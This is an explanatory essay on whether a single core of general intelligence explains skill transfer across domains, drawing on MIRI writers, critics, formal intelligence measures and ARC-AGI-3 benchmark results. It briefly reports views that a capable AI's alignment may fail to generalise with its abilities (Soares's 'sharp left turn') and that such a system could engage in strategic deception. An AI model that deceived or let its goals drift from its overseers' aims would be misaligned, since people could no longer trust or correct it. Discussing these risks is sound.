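# The core-of-general-intelligence hypothesis and the transfer of skill between domains

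## What the hypothesis claims and what its rivals claim

The core-of-general-intelligence hypothesis is that a single shared capacity produces competence across many domains, including unfamiliar ones. A domain here means a field of tasks that draw on similar knowledge and methods, such as chess, contract law or programming. The main rival, the ensemble hypothesis, is that general competence consists of many separate skills, each of which a person or a machine has to acquire. Psychologists have argued over versions of this question for more than a century. Developers have now built AI systems that are superhuman at much of mathematics and programming, which raises the practical question of what we can infer about how well the same systems would run a company, plan a biology experiment or judge which AI research project is worth doing, if nobody trained them for those things.

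Part of the difficulty lies in how the systems learn. Developers train a language model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next fragment of a very large and varied body of text from what came before, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the right prediction more likely. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, and the program strengthens the tendencies that led to rewarded attempts. Mathematics and programming suit this later stage unusually well because software can compare a final answer with the correct one, or run code against tests, without a human judge. The usual name for such training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

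Transfer is a change in performance on one task caused by training on another. It is near when the tasks are alike, as when Spanish lessons help with Portuguese, and far when they are not, as it would be if chess lessons helped with contract law. Transfer can also be negative, meaning that training on one task worsens performance on another. With language models, it is hard to identify a field "nobody trained them for", because the pretraining text covers almost everything people write about. A model has usually processed a lot of text about contract law before its developers begin rewarding it for correct proofs. If its legal answers then improve, the training on proofs may have created a new ability, or it may only have made the model better at using legal knowledge it already had.

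### Four claims that travel together

People who write about general intelligence often slide between four claims:

- **A.** Performance in different domains correlates. Whoever, or whatever, does well in one tends to do well in the others.
- **B.** One underlying capacity causes that correlation.
- **C.** Training in a few domains raises the capacity, and so improves performance in domains that the training never touched.
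- **D.** The capacity is all or nothing, and acquiring it causes a jump in ability. This is the threshold version of the core hypothesis.

A little notation helps to keep them apart. Suppose that the score of system $i$ in domain $d$ is

$$s_{id} = \lambda_d\, g_i + k_{id}$$

where $g_i$ is the system's amount of shared capacity, $\lambda_d$ is how heavily domain $d$ depends on it, and $k_{id}$ is skill and knowledge specific to that domain. Claim A concerns only the left-hand side: across systems, the scores rise and fall together. Claim B is that $g$ is a real property of the systems and explains the pattern. Claim C adds that training in one domain raises $g$ as well as that domain's own $k$. On claim D, $g$ takes just two values, and the switch from low to high lifts every score with a sizeable $\lambda$. The ensemble hypothesis sets $\lambda$ near zero everywhere, so that the $k$ terms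 do all the work. (Adding the two terms is a convenience. The capacity might matter mainly by making $k$ grow faster, and some of the disagreement below turns on exactly that.)

Skills can be correlated without depending on a common capacity. Children of wealthy parents may tend to be better than average at both piano and skiing because their parents pay for lessons in both. Similarly, if each new AI model is trained on more data for law, medicine and programming, newer models will beat older ones at all three, even if the skills are unrelated inside the model. The research group Epoch AI calls a world where a common capacity explains the correlation "deep", and one where it doesn't "contingent".

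A common capacity also doesn't have to respond to training. A faster processor speeds up every program on a computer, but rewriting the spreadsheet software to run faster doesn't speed up the games. Similarly, a language model's size and pretraining might fix its shared capacity, while later training on mathematics improves only its mathematics.

A capacity that responds to training and spreads to other activities can still grow gradually. Running, for example, improves aerobic fitness, which also helps with cycling and swimming, but there is no threshold at which a runner becomes a general athlete. For aerobic fitness, claims A, B and C all hold within their range, and D is false.

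Transfer between two domains is weak evidence for a single core, since the domains may overlap. Someone who studies calculus gets better at physics, for example, because physics uses calculus. To support claim C, the gains have to appear in domains with no apparent overlap, and often nobody knows in advance how much two domains really have in common.

The answer to the practical question depends on which of the four claims is true. If only A is true, excellence in mathematics is a good sign of excellence elsewhere among systems built in the usual way, but a poor sign once a developer has pushed hard on mathematics in particular. (Similarly, taller people tend to weigh more, but gaining weight does not make anyone taller.) If B is true, we need to know whether the high score came from the shared capacity or the domain-specific skill, and we cannot tell from the score alone. If C is true, the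 training that made the system superhuman at mathematics also made it better at other things, by a measurable amount. If D is true, we need to know whether the system has passed the threshold, because if it has, skill in other domains should follow before long.

### Why anyone expects a core

Much of the recent argument derives from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In an October 2008 blog post, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation. Optimisation is steering events into a small set of preferred outcomes, as a chess program steers the board towards positions it has won. Its efficiency is the amount of optimisation divided by the resources used, or by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into the system. "Cross-domain" excludes the chess program, however well it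 plays, because it works in only one domain. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) uses a similar definition from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in which intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

These definitions leave open what is inside the system. A bundle of a thousand specialised programs would qualify if it covered enough ground. The efficiency clause counts slightly against such a bundle, which looks much less impressive if its designers had to build each program separately. Still, it would take a further argument to show that a system meeting the definition must have a core.

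Yudkowsky states the hypothesis in a 2022 MIRI essay, *AGI Ruin* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). He asserts that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated cognitive machines work at all, and why general intelligence exists instead of a heap of unrelated special-purpose solutions. His reasoning is roughly that questions such as "what is my environment like?" and "which of my actions would bring this about?" have close to a single right answer. When a system gets them wrong, its predictions fail, and training corrects the machinery responsible. After enough corrections in different settings, the system ends up with machinery that works in all of them. He compares this to arithmetic. If a system trains on enough sums, its workings come to reflect the common structure of arithmetic, and it becomes hard to make it answer 555 to 222 + 222 while getting all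 other sums right.

Arithmetic is a favorable example, though, because everyone already knows that a short list of rules covers all of it. The dispute is over whether proving theorems and running a company have an equally short list in common, and the essay mostly asserts, rather than shows, that they share something like it. When MIRI's writers do cite evidence, it is about humans. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* describes general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics even though evolution never selected anyone for astrophysics, and it relies mainly on the contrast with chimpanzees.

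A "core" in this sense need not be one simple component. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes general intelligence as a complex supersystem of interdependent, internally specialised processes. This differs from the ensemble hypothesis, under which each domain needs parts of its own. Under the core hypothesis, the same specialised parts serve every domain, just as a car engine's hundreds of specialised parts drive the car on every road.

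Nate Soares (2022), also of MIRI, turned the idea into a forecast. At some point, on this view, some team will have an AI that generalises far enough outside its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. Humanity, after all, reached the Moon without first spending generations weeding out the worst rocket engineers. Soares calls the moment a "sharp left turn", and explains it with the image of an attractor well, a basin into which systems slide from many starting points. Very different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, and so systems under enough pressure fall towards it. (Soares's main concern is a further claim, that a system's alignment with human aims will not generalise along with its abilities.)

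This is claim C with a good deal of D mixed in, and the two don't fit together perfectly. Soares remarks that humans have not fallen very far into the well and do impressive things anyway, which suggests a matter of degree, while the "turn" suggests an event. He also says that the post summarises the position instead of arguing for it, so it is best read as a clear statement of what the core hypothesis would mean for AI. Soares allows that watching AI pass notable capability thresholds without any such turn could count against the position.

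Someone can believe in a core of general intelligence and still deny that language models have one. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues for a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and places it in the learning algorithm of the human cortex. Byrnes thinks that language models lack this core, that no amount of further training will give it to them, even with verifiable rewards, and that developers are compensating with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering labour. Byrnes uses industrial design as an example. Economists tend to assume that people will have to do research and development to adapt AI to such a field, while many AI researchers reply that other AIs will do that work. Byrnes thinks nobody will need to do it, because a system with the core can learn industrial design on its own, as can any of the eight billion people who share roughly one brain design.

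So Byrnes accepts claim B for brains and denies claim C for language models. Although he firmly believes in the core, on his view a language model's superhuman mathematics would be all $k$ and no $g$, and we could infer next to nothing from it about the model's prospects elsewhere. He also expects a jump, with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work between a first impressive prototype of the new kind of AI and superintelligence. A commenter on his post objected that a simple method can still take a long time to develop. A guide of some thirty pages could convey much of how modern language models work, yet it took many years of research to reach them. The objection seems right, and it separates two ideas that the word "core" runs together, how simple the method is and how long it takes to develop.

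### Is the capacity all or nothing?

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (Thane Ruthenis, 2023) is the most explicit defence of the threshold version. Ruthenis holds that general intelligence is a binary property and that systems that have it work differently from those that don't.

The central argument is an analogy with Turing-completeness. A set of rules for manipulating data is Turing-complete if, given enough memory and time, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. An ordinary programming language is Turing-complete, but a pocket calculator is not. Any Turing-complete system can imitate any other, while a system that falls just short cannot, so at least one important capability is binary. Ruthenis adds a second analogy, with probability theory, where only one method of reasoning satisfies a few modest requirements for consistency. If that can be true of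 inference, perhaps reality also allows only one way to be generally capable.

Ruthenis then argues that human thought is universal in the same sense. People can build a mental model of any mathematical object. They can also combine objects into new ones, as when they treat a long sequence of chess moves as a strategy or a crowd of traders as a market. The new objects follow very different rules from their parts, and people can master those rules too. Any agent smaller than the world it lives in must do this, because it cannot hold the world in full detail or know in advance what the next useful level of description will look like. Human memory is still limited, but Ruthenis considers this a difference of quantity, which pen and paper can ease.

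On this account, the jump comes in two steps. The general component first forms inside the system, and people notice it only later, because at the start it may have little computing power, be used rarely, and be overridden by older habits whenever they conflict. Ruthenis admits that this makes the view hard to test. If a language model is told that a made-up word stands for −1 and is asked for 3 plus the word, it answers 2. Ruthenis explains that the model has a template for arithmetic with a slot for variable names. This template sits below one for solving equations, which sits below one for mathematical reasoning, and so on up through all the subjects in the training text. On this explanation, the model fills slots and never makes a new template. If so, success at a novel board game proves little, since the game may be close to a couple of games the model already knows.

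Readers should be wary of a theory that can accommodate nearly any observed success in this way. But the hypothesis does rule out a system whose general intelligence is confined to mathematics. Ruthenis argues that different branches of mathematics contain objects that behave in drastically different ways, so a system that invents a new branch must grasp unfamiliar abstractions and work out how to navigate them. On this view, a system that can do that has the machinery for everything else, including strategic deception. In 2023 Ruthenis could still cite the lack of scientific breakthroughs as a sign that language models were below the threshold. AI has since settled famous open problems in mathematics, so a defender of the view must now say either that AI has crossed the threshold or that settling an old conjecture is less demanding than founding a new field.

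A commenter on Ruthenis's essay raised a better objection than most published ones, pointing out that Turing-completeness is an extremely low threshold. A computer with a single instruction can meet it, and so can Rule 110, in which a row of cells, each on or off, changes step by step according to a table with eight entries. It is also the last threshold of its kind, because further improvement comes from more memory and better programs, neither of which has a threshold. If cognition is like that, the neural networks of the mid-1990s may already have passed the last threshold, and there would be no further jump to expect.

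Ruthenis replied that general intelligence is a planning algorithm that can immediately use any new model of the world the system builds, and is not Turing-completeness itself. If you lost all memory of noughts and crosses, heard the rules, and had an hour to think before playing a machine that moves at random, you would win comfortably. You would do so mainly by seeing from the rules that the centre square is worth having, rather than by rehearsing thousands of games in your head. On Ruthenis's account, a simpler mind would have to learn the centre square's value from experience.

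The critic was not persuaded, and argued that researchers have had general planning algorithms for a long time. One is AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with every computable model of its surroundings. Neither AIXI nor the practical approximations to it have brought gains to match their generality. In the critic's view, gains have come from the slow accumulation of particular concepts, tricks and data. A minimal machine can in principle run any program, but that does not make it easy to find the program you want. By the end, the two agreed on little except that progress would need, in Ruthenis's words, "building mathematical frameworks and empirically testing them".

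The critic seems to have the stronger argument, at least about the analogy with Turing-completeness. Turing-completeness concerns what a system could compute with unlimited time and memory, whereas skill is what it can do with limited amounts of both. Ruthenis's amended proposal, the planner that accepts any new concept, is more interesting but no longer obviously binary. A planner can make good, middling or poor use of a new concept, and children learning a card game show the whole range. It is therefore unclear why the planner would inherit an all-or-nothing character from Turing-completeness, as Ruthenis says it does.

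The same analogy came up again in a public exchange in December 2025. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said that general intelligence does not exist and that people only seem general to themselves, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that the human brain and current AI models are both approximate Turing machines, able in theory to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, though he granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun co-wrote, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reply that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, which they think far from obvious, limits of memory, time and attention leave people able to handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.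 They point out that an easily written program can beat Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever.

If current AI models are already general in Hassabis's sense, the threshold in claim D cannot explain why one of them is better than another, or why any of them is good at proofs and bad at something else. In a comment for the journal *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, argue on different grounds that present language models already count as generally intelligent. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they note that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. Even if they are right, a threshold that every model of interest has passed cannot explain the differences between those models, so the practical question still depends on claims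 B and C.

### Competence as an ensemble

*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer DragonGod on the forum LessWrong, states the rival hypothesis most clearly. DragonGod accepts Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence and asks what could satisfy it. The compact hypothesis holds that some algorithms work efficiently across real-world domains and are not assembled from narrower ones. Efficiency is part of the claim because even random search eventually solves every finite problem. The ensemble hypothesis holds that such general algorithms either do not exist or are too slow to be useful, and that a general intelligence instead uses many narrow problem-solvers with some means of choosing, generating and combining them.

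The two hypotheses differ on transfer between domains. If a compact algorithm for prediction exists, improving prediction in one domain improves it in several or all of the others, and a system could learn one domain and extrapolate somewhat to the rest. If prediction is an ensemble, a system has to learn each domain to predict well in it. DragonGod concludes that investment in better thinking brings returns in every domain at once under the compact hypothesis, but only in one domain under the ensemble hypothesis, where those returns then diminish. Very strong general intelligence might therefore arrive slowly or never be worth the investment if the ensemble hypothesis is true.

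DragonGod's evidence comes mostly from the brain. Damage to one region of the visual cortex can leave a person unable to recognise faces but still able to tell objects apart, and in rare cases the reverse happens. Babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones at six months, but by nine months they are better with human faces. We would not expect a fully general face-recogniser to narrow like that. However, DragonGod acknowledges that the visual cortex of people born blind takes on other work, such as reading braille. This looks more like one flexible learning system that specialises according to its input. Adults clearly have specialised circuits, but the core hypothesis depends on whether a single process built them.

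There is also a mathematical argument. The no-free-lunch theorems show that, averaged over all possible problems of a certain kind, every search method does equally well, so a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others. Goldfeder and colleagues use the same result to argue that AI should specialise. But the average gives equal weight to problems with no pattern at all, and the problems that arise in the world are not distributed that way. A method can beat its rivals on every problem that actually arises and lose only on random noise. DragonGod recognises this and makes a weaker claim, that the more exploitable structure the world's problems have, the better a compact method can do. That is reasonable, but it depends on how much structure there is and whether different domains share it, which are open empirical questions. Goldfeder and colleagues also make a more practical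 argument, that a system which devotes all its resources to one task will usually beat a system that spreads them over many. That may well be true, but the generalist could still be good at everything.

A commenter on DragonGod's essay argued that two options are too few. A mind could apply one process to everything, use a fixed stock of special-purpose processes, or need special-purpose processes but grow new ones as required. People seem to be somewhere between the second and third. DragonGod replied that the ensemble hypothesis had always referred to the third kind of mind, and that a fixed stock would be impractical in a world with so many kinds of problem.

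That reply brings the hypotheses closer together than their names suggest. If one general process produces all the special-purpose ones, it is a shared capacity, and a defender of the core hypothesis could call it the core. Goldfeder and colleagues come close to this view too. They reject the word "general" for humans, but they praise the human ability to adapt and propose judging AI by how quickly it learns new tasks. The remaining dispute is about what improvement looks like. DragonGod separates improving a particular skill from improving the process that produces skills, and argues that the latter makes a system learn new domains faster without making it better at the domains it already knows. The commenter's chess example supports a similar conclusion. Part of getting good at chess is learning about particular arrangements of pieces, and that knowledge is useless even for Go, whatever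 sort of mind has acquired it. Both hypotheses therefore predict some failure of transfer, and such a failure counts against the core hypothesis only if training in one field also fails to make the next field easier to learn.

The table shows what each claim implies for the three kinds of evidence most relevant to the question. The ensemble row describes the plain form of the hypothesis, in which new skills come one at a time and help each other only where they overlap.

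| Claim | Training people | Scores of AI models on benchmarks | Training an AI in a single domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** Performance correlates | Implies nothing about practice | Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others | Implies nothing |
| **B.** One capacity causes it | People with more of the capacity do better in most fields; practice need not raise it | The correlation survives among models whose developers worked on different domains | Gains elsewhere only if the training alters the capacity |
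| **C.** Training raises the capacity | Practice in a few fields helps in unrelated ones | Scores rise even in fields that developers did not target | Gains in distant domains, growing with the amount of training |
| **D.** All or nothing, with a jump | Little, if all healthy adults already have the capacity | A sudden rise on many unrelated tests at about the same time | Little far transfer at first, then abrupt improvement in many domains |
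| **Ensemble hypothesis** | Practice helps with the trained skill and its near neighbours | Scores move together only as far as developers train for many domains at once | Gains in the trained domain and overlapping ones; no change or losses elsewhere |

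## Skill and the ability to acquire skill

The word "general" can describe a learning method, a trained system, or that system's ability to learn more. A learning method is general if the same procedure produces skill in many domains. A trained system is general if it already performs well in many domains. Its ability to learn is general if it picks up unfamiliar domains quickly, regardless of what it can already do. Even a person can have a general ability to learn without having general skill. A bright fifteen-year-old, for example, could learn almost any job but can do hardly any of them yet.

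### One method, three networks

AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind announced in 2017, separates skill from the ability to acquire it more sharply. It begins with the rules of a game and a neural network whose parameters are set at random. Given a board position, the network estimates how promising each legal move is and how likely the player is to win. A search procedure uses those estimates to explore possible continuations and choose a move. The program plays many games against itself, and training brings the network's move estimates closer to the search's choices and its win estimates closer to the games' results. As the network improves, so does the search, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

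Only the rules in that loop are specific to one game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) records that the same design learned chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, and beat the strongest program in each. But each game needed its own network, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that in chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and its opponent Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero could win with so few because its network had learned which lines of play to examine in chess. That knowledge is no use in Go, which is probably why the skill does not transfer.

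So AlphaZero's method is fairly general, but each trained network is narrow. DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each game, so AlphaZero doesn't show that a trained network could learn another. This matters for the core hypothesis because a general learning method can produce narrow systems. Byrnes, for example, places the core in the learning algorithm of the cortex. Even if he is right about brains and someone found an equally general algorithm for machines, we couldn't assume that a system that had used it to master mathematics would be any good at law, which it would have to learn first. In people, the difference between the ability to learn and the skills learned is easy to miss because the same brain does the learning and stores the results.

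A language model's breadth comes from pretraining on text about nearly everything. Developers normally stop adjusting the model's internal numbers before they release it. Any later learning happens within its context, the text available to it while it works, which can include its own notes.

*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Alice and Beth, who have each moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid the rush hour, and perhaps even design the streets of another town. The page then recommends judging generality by how much something learns rather than by how much it knows.

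The example contains two kinds of generality, though. Beth's map is knowledge of one town. If she moves again, she'll need a new map, and being good at making maps will help her. Within chess, AlphaZero's chess network is like Beth, since it can handle positions nobody has reached before, but it can't produce anything similar for Go. A theorem-proving model might similarly have a deep and flexible grasp of mathematics but no special ability to learn anything else.

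*If Anyone Builds It* also states that generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not even play draughts. The algorithms that later mastered Go needed only modest changes to excel at chess and Atari video games, but they still couldn't fetch milk from the store. This view is hard to reconcile with the threshold version of the core hypothesis, though it comes from the people most associated with the idea of a core.

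### Three ways to measure it

According to *If Anyone Builds It*, there is no mature formal theory of generality. Several formal definitions exist, but they measure different things.

The most ambitious is in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where Legg and Hutter turned their verbal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

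Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, which is a measure of its complexity. The formula adds up the agent's expected rewards across all these environments. It halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity, so an environment with ten more bits counts about a thousandth as much.

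Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so a high score requires learning. But the formula ignores how much computing the agent needs, and it does not distinguish an agent that works out an answer from one whose designer built the answer in. There is also no general way to calculate $K$. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can only approach the measure in the limit, which makes it hard to build a practical test. The weights rest on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this principle as a justification for the formula.

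François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. His full formula has many terms, but it comes to roughly this:

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\; \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

The difficulty of generalising is how far the test situations differ from anything the system practised on. If two programs reach the same standard at a card game, and one needed a million practice games while the other needed fifty, the second is far more intelligent by this measure. High skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough practice or built-in knowledge. In the rest of this account, learning efficiency means how much skill a system gains in a new domain from a given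 amount of experience.

Of the three definitions, Chollet's is the closest to what the core hypothesis needs, but it is awkward to apply to language models. Someone has to choose the range of tasks and decide what counts as a model's prior knowledge of a task when pretraining has covered most of what people have written. The denominator also leaves out computation, so a system that thinks for a month about each example could still count as efficient.

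Another measure leaves learning aside and looks at how a system's successes are distributed. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, draw on it, and credit it to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021). Sort all the tasks by difficulty $h$, and let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks at that difficulty which the system gets right. Then define

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

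$\Psi$ is capability, $S$ is spread and $\Gamma$ is generality. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5 and a spread of zero, so its generality is infinite. A system that solves half the tasks at every level also has a capability of 5, but its spread is 5 and its generality is only 0.2. A third system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has infinite generality but a capability of only 1. People often say that AI models do astonishing things and then fail at something easy, which corresponds to low generality.

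How general a model looks depends on how we measure the difficulty of tasks. A model that proves theorems but does errands badly will look very ungeneral if we rate tasks by how hard people find them, but its pattern of successes and failures may look quite orderly if we rate them by how much computing they need.

Dhar and colleagues use the measure to argue that we can evaluate breadth without supposing that any underlying "intelligence" explains it. They point out that the models that lead on Chollet's puzzles are not always the ones people prefer in conversation. They also imagine three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises performance over all three sports and succeeds. The second prepares only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third assumes a general "athletic intelligence" and fails, because the sports make incompatible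 demands. But the story simply assumes this incompatibility, and the two sides disagree about whether real domains have it. A tester who can sample every task of interest doesn't need to assume a hidden capacity, but someone who has seen only a model's mathematics and wants to predict how well it will do in biology needs some assumption about what connects the two.

### Why no learner is best at everything

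The no-free-lunch theorem applies to learning as well as to search. Suppose a learner sees the correct labels for some inputs and has to guess the rest. If we average over every possible labelling, giving each the same weight, all learners are equally accurate on the inputs they haven't seen.

A case with three inputs shows why. If each label is 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions, written 000, 001 and so on. The learner sees the first two labels and guesses the third, for example by repeating the last label it saw.

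| Labels seen | Functions still possible | Guess | Function on which the guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000, 001 | 0 | 000 |
| 0, 1 | 010, 011 | 1 | 011 |
| 1, 0 | 100, 101 | 0 | 100 |
| 1, 1 | 110, 111 | 1 | 111 |

The rule predicts the third label correctly for four of the eight functions. So does every other rule, including the opposite one, because the first two labels always leave two possible functions, which differ on the third label.

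Now suppose that 000 and 111 each turn up 35% of the time, and the other six functions 5% each. Repeating the last label is then right 80% of the time, and the opposite rule 20%. The theorem still holds, but its average weights all eight functions equally, and here they aren't equally common.

With more inputs, equal weighting means that nearly all the functions in the average are close to random noise, where nobody expects learning to work. Fewer than one labelling in a thousand can come from a program more than ten bits shorter than the plain list of labels. Legg and Hutter's weights instead favour environments with short descriptions. Under those weights, the best agent is AIXI, the theoretical planner from the debate about thresholds, which no real computer could run. So the theorem rules out a learner that is best at every conceivable problem, but there could still be one that is best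 at the problems our world contains, provided those problems have regularities in common.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system which spreads its resources over many tasks will lose to a specialist. They assume that each task needs its own share of the resources. If one piece of machinery serves a thousand tasks, as the core hypothesis holds, the resources spent on it don't have to be divided by a thousand. The argument is therefore persuasive mainly to people who already accept the ensemble hypothesis.

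### Are people general?

The February 2026 paper by Goldfeder and colleagues separates two reasons for calling people general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can plan, walk, see, reason about objects and do many other things. The second is that people can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They reply that both reasons count only abilities that matter to humans. Evolution made us good at locomotion, which is hard for computers, and poor at chess, which is easy for them. Some animals navigate by echolocation, and we can't. They argue that we feel general because we cannot perceive the tasks we can't do.

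In the December 2025 exchange with LeCun, Hassabis also objected that this view confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every computable environment, and general intelligence, as they read Hassabis, would mean adapting to any computable task given enough time and resources.

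Defenders of general intelligence don't need to claim that human intelligence is universal, or that people can learn to play chess as well as the best programs. If Anyone Builds It grants that neither is true, and claims only that humans are immensely more general than Deep Blue. People have designed machines that let them dive deeper than sperm whales and fly faster than falcons, although their ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. What Goldfeder and colleagues say about Carlsen and echolocation doesn't refute that comparison. They describe an "incredible ability to adapt and specialize" in humans, within the range of tasks we evolved to address. But that range can't be very narrow, since it includes quantum mechanics.

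Much of this disagreement is about terminology. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a replacement term, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they define as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They acknowledge that this definition, which emphasizes the speed of learning, is very close to Chollet's, but they refuse to call the ability general and see no reason to use humans as the standard. They do not specify which tasks count as useful.

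Disagreement remains about whether one system should do everything. Goldfeder and colleagues expect an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to do each task worse than a specialist. Their best example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that transformed protein structure prediction because its designers built it for that task alone. They also point to language models that send each query through only some of their parts, which they take as evidence that a broad system needs specialised parts. That may be true, but much of such a model is usually still used for every query, and a single general process may have produced the specialised parts, as with DragonGod's ensemble.

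### How well models learn something new

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks that today's models lack this ability. In a November 2025 interview, published as Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was puzzled that they do so well on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, and when asked to fix that, bring back the first.

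His explanation uses two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through every problem, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel thought the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. Models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every past competition problem and then generate more. Companies have teams that build new training tasks, and he suspects that these teams take ideas from the tests they want models to score well on.

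The comparison shows how to interpret a score, not that 10,000 hours of practice did any harm. In the notation of the previous section, two students with equal scores $s$ can have very different amounts of shared capacity $g$, and we can tell from their hours of practice which of them owes the score to domain-specific skill $k$. A score in mathematics is much more informative once we know how much mathematics the student or model trained on, which for current models is an enormous amount.

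Sutskever also argues that the human advantage comes from a better way of learning. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, but evolution may have supplied most of the vision and coordination. It can't have supplied much for mathematics or programming, which are too recent, yet people learn those reliably too. He adds that a human being is not an artificial general intelligence in the usual sense, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on learning continually. The superintelligence he wants to build would be like an eager fifteen-year-old who can learn any job. His view is close to LeCun's, although they would describe it differently.

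Chollet's puzzles are the best-known attempt to test this. In ARC-AGI-2, the system sees a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the player gets a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a list of legal actions, and has to discover what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the system takes with the number people need when they first play the game. To score 100%, a system must finish every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

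At first the results fitted Sutskever's claim very well. The best entry in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Zeng and colleagues report that the best verified score of any leading model on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% in March 2026 and still only 7.78% in July. GPT-5.6 Sol, which achieved the July score, had already settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous old problem in mathematics. It seemed unable to learn a simple puzzle game despite its superhuman ability in mathematics.

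Part of that failure was due to memory. A model plays through a harness, the software that passes it each observation and stores what the model is allowed to keep. OpenAI found in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high once it could retain its earlier reasoning and compress a long history when space ran out. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. On the public games, this harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model's weights. A good deal of that second gain came from the engineers, who supplied a method of investigation as well as a memory.

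Newer models need less help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) describes how the model recorded the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules in its own shorthand. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the December results for Astra's successor and for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In the results below, the standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the developer's adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

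| Model | Standard harness | Developer's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

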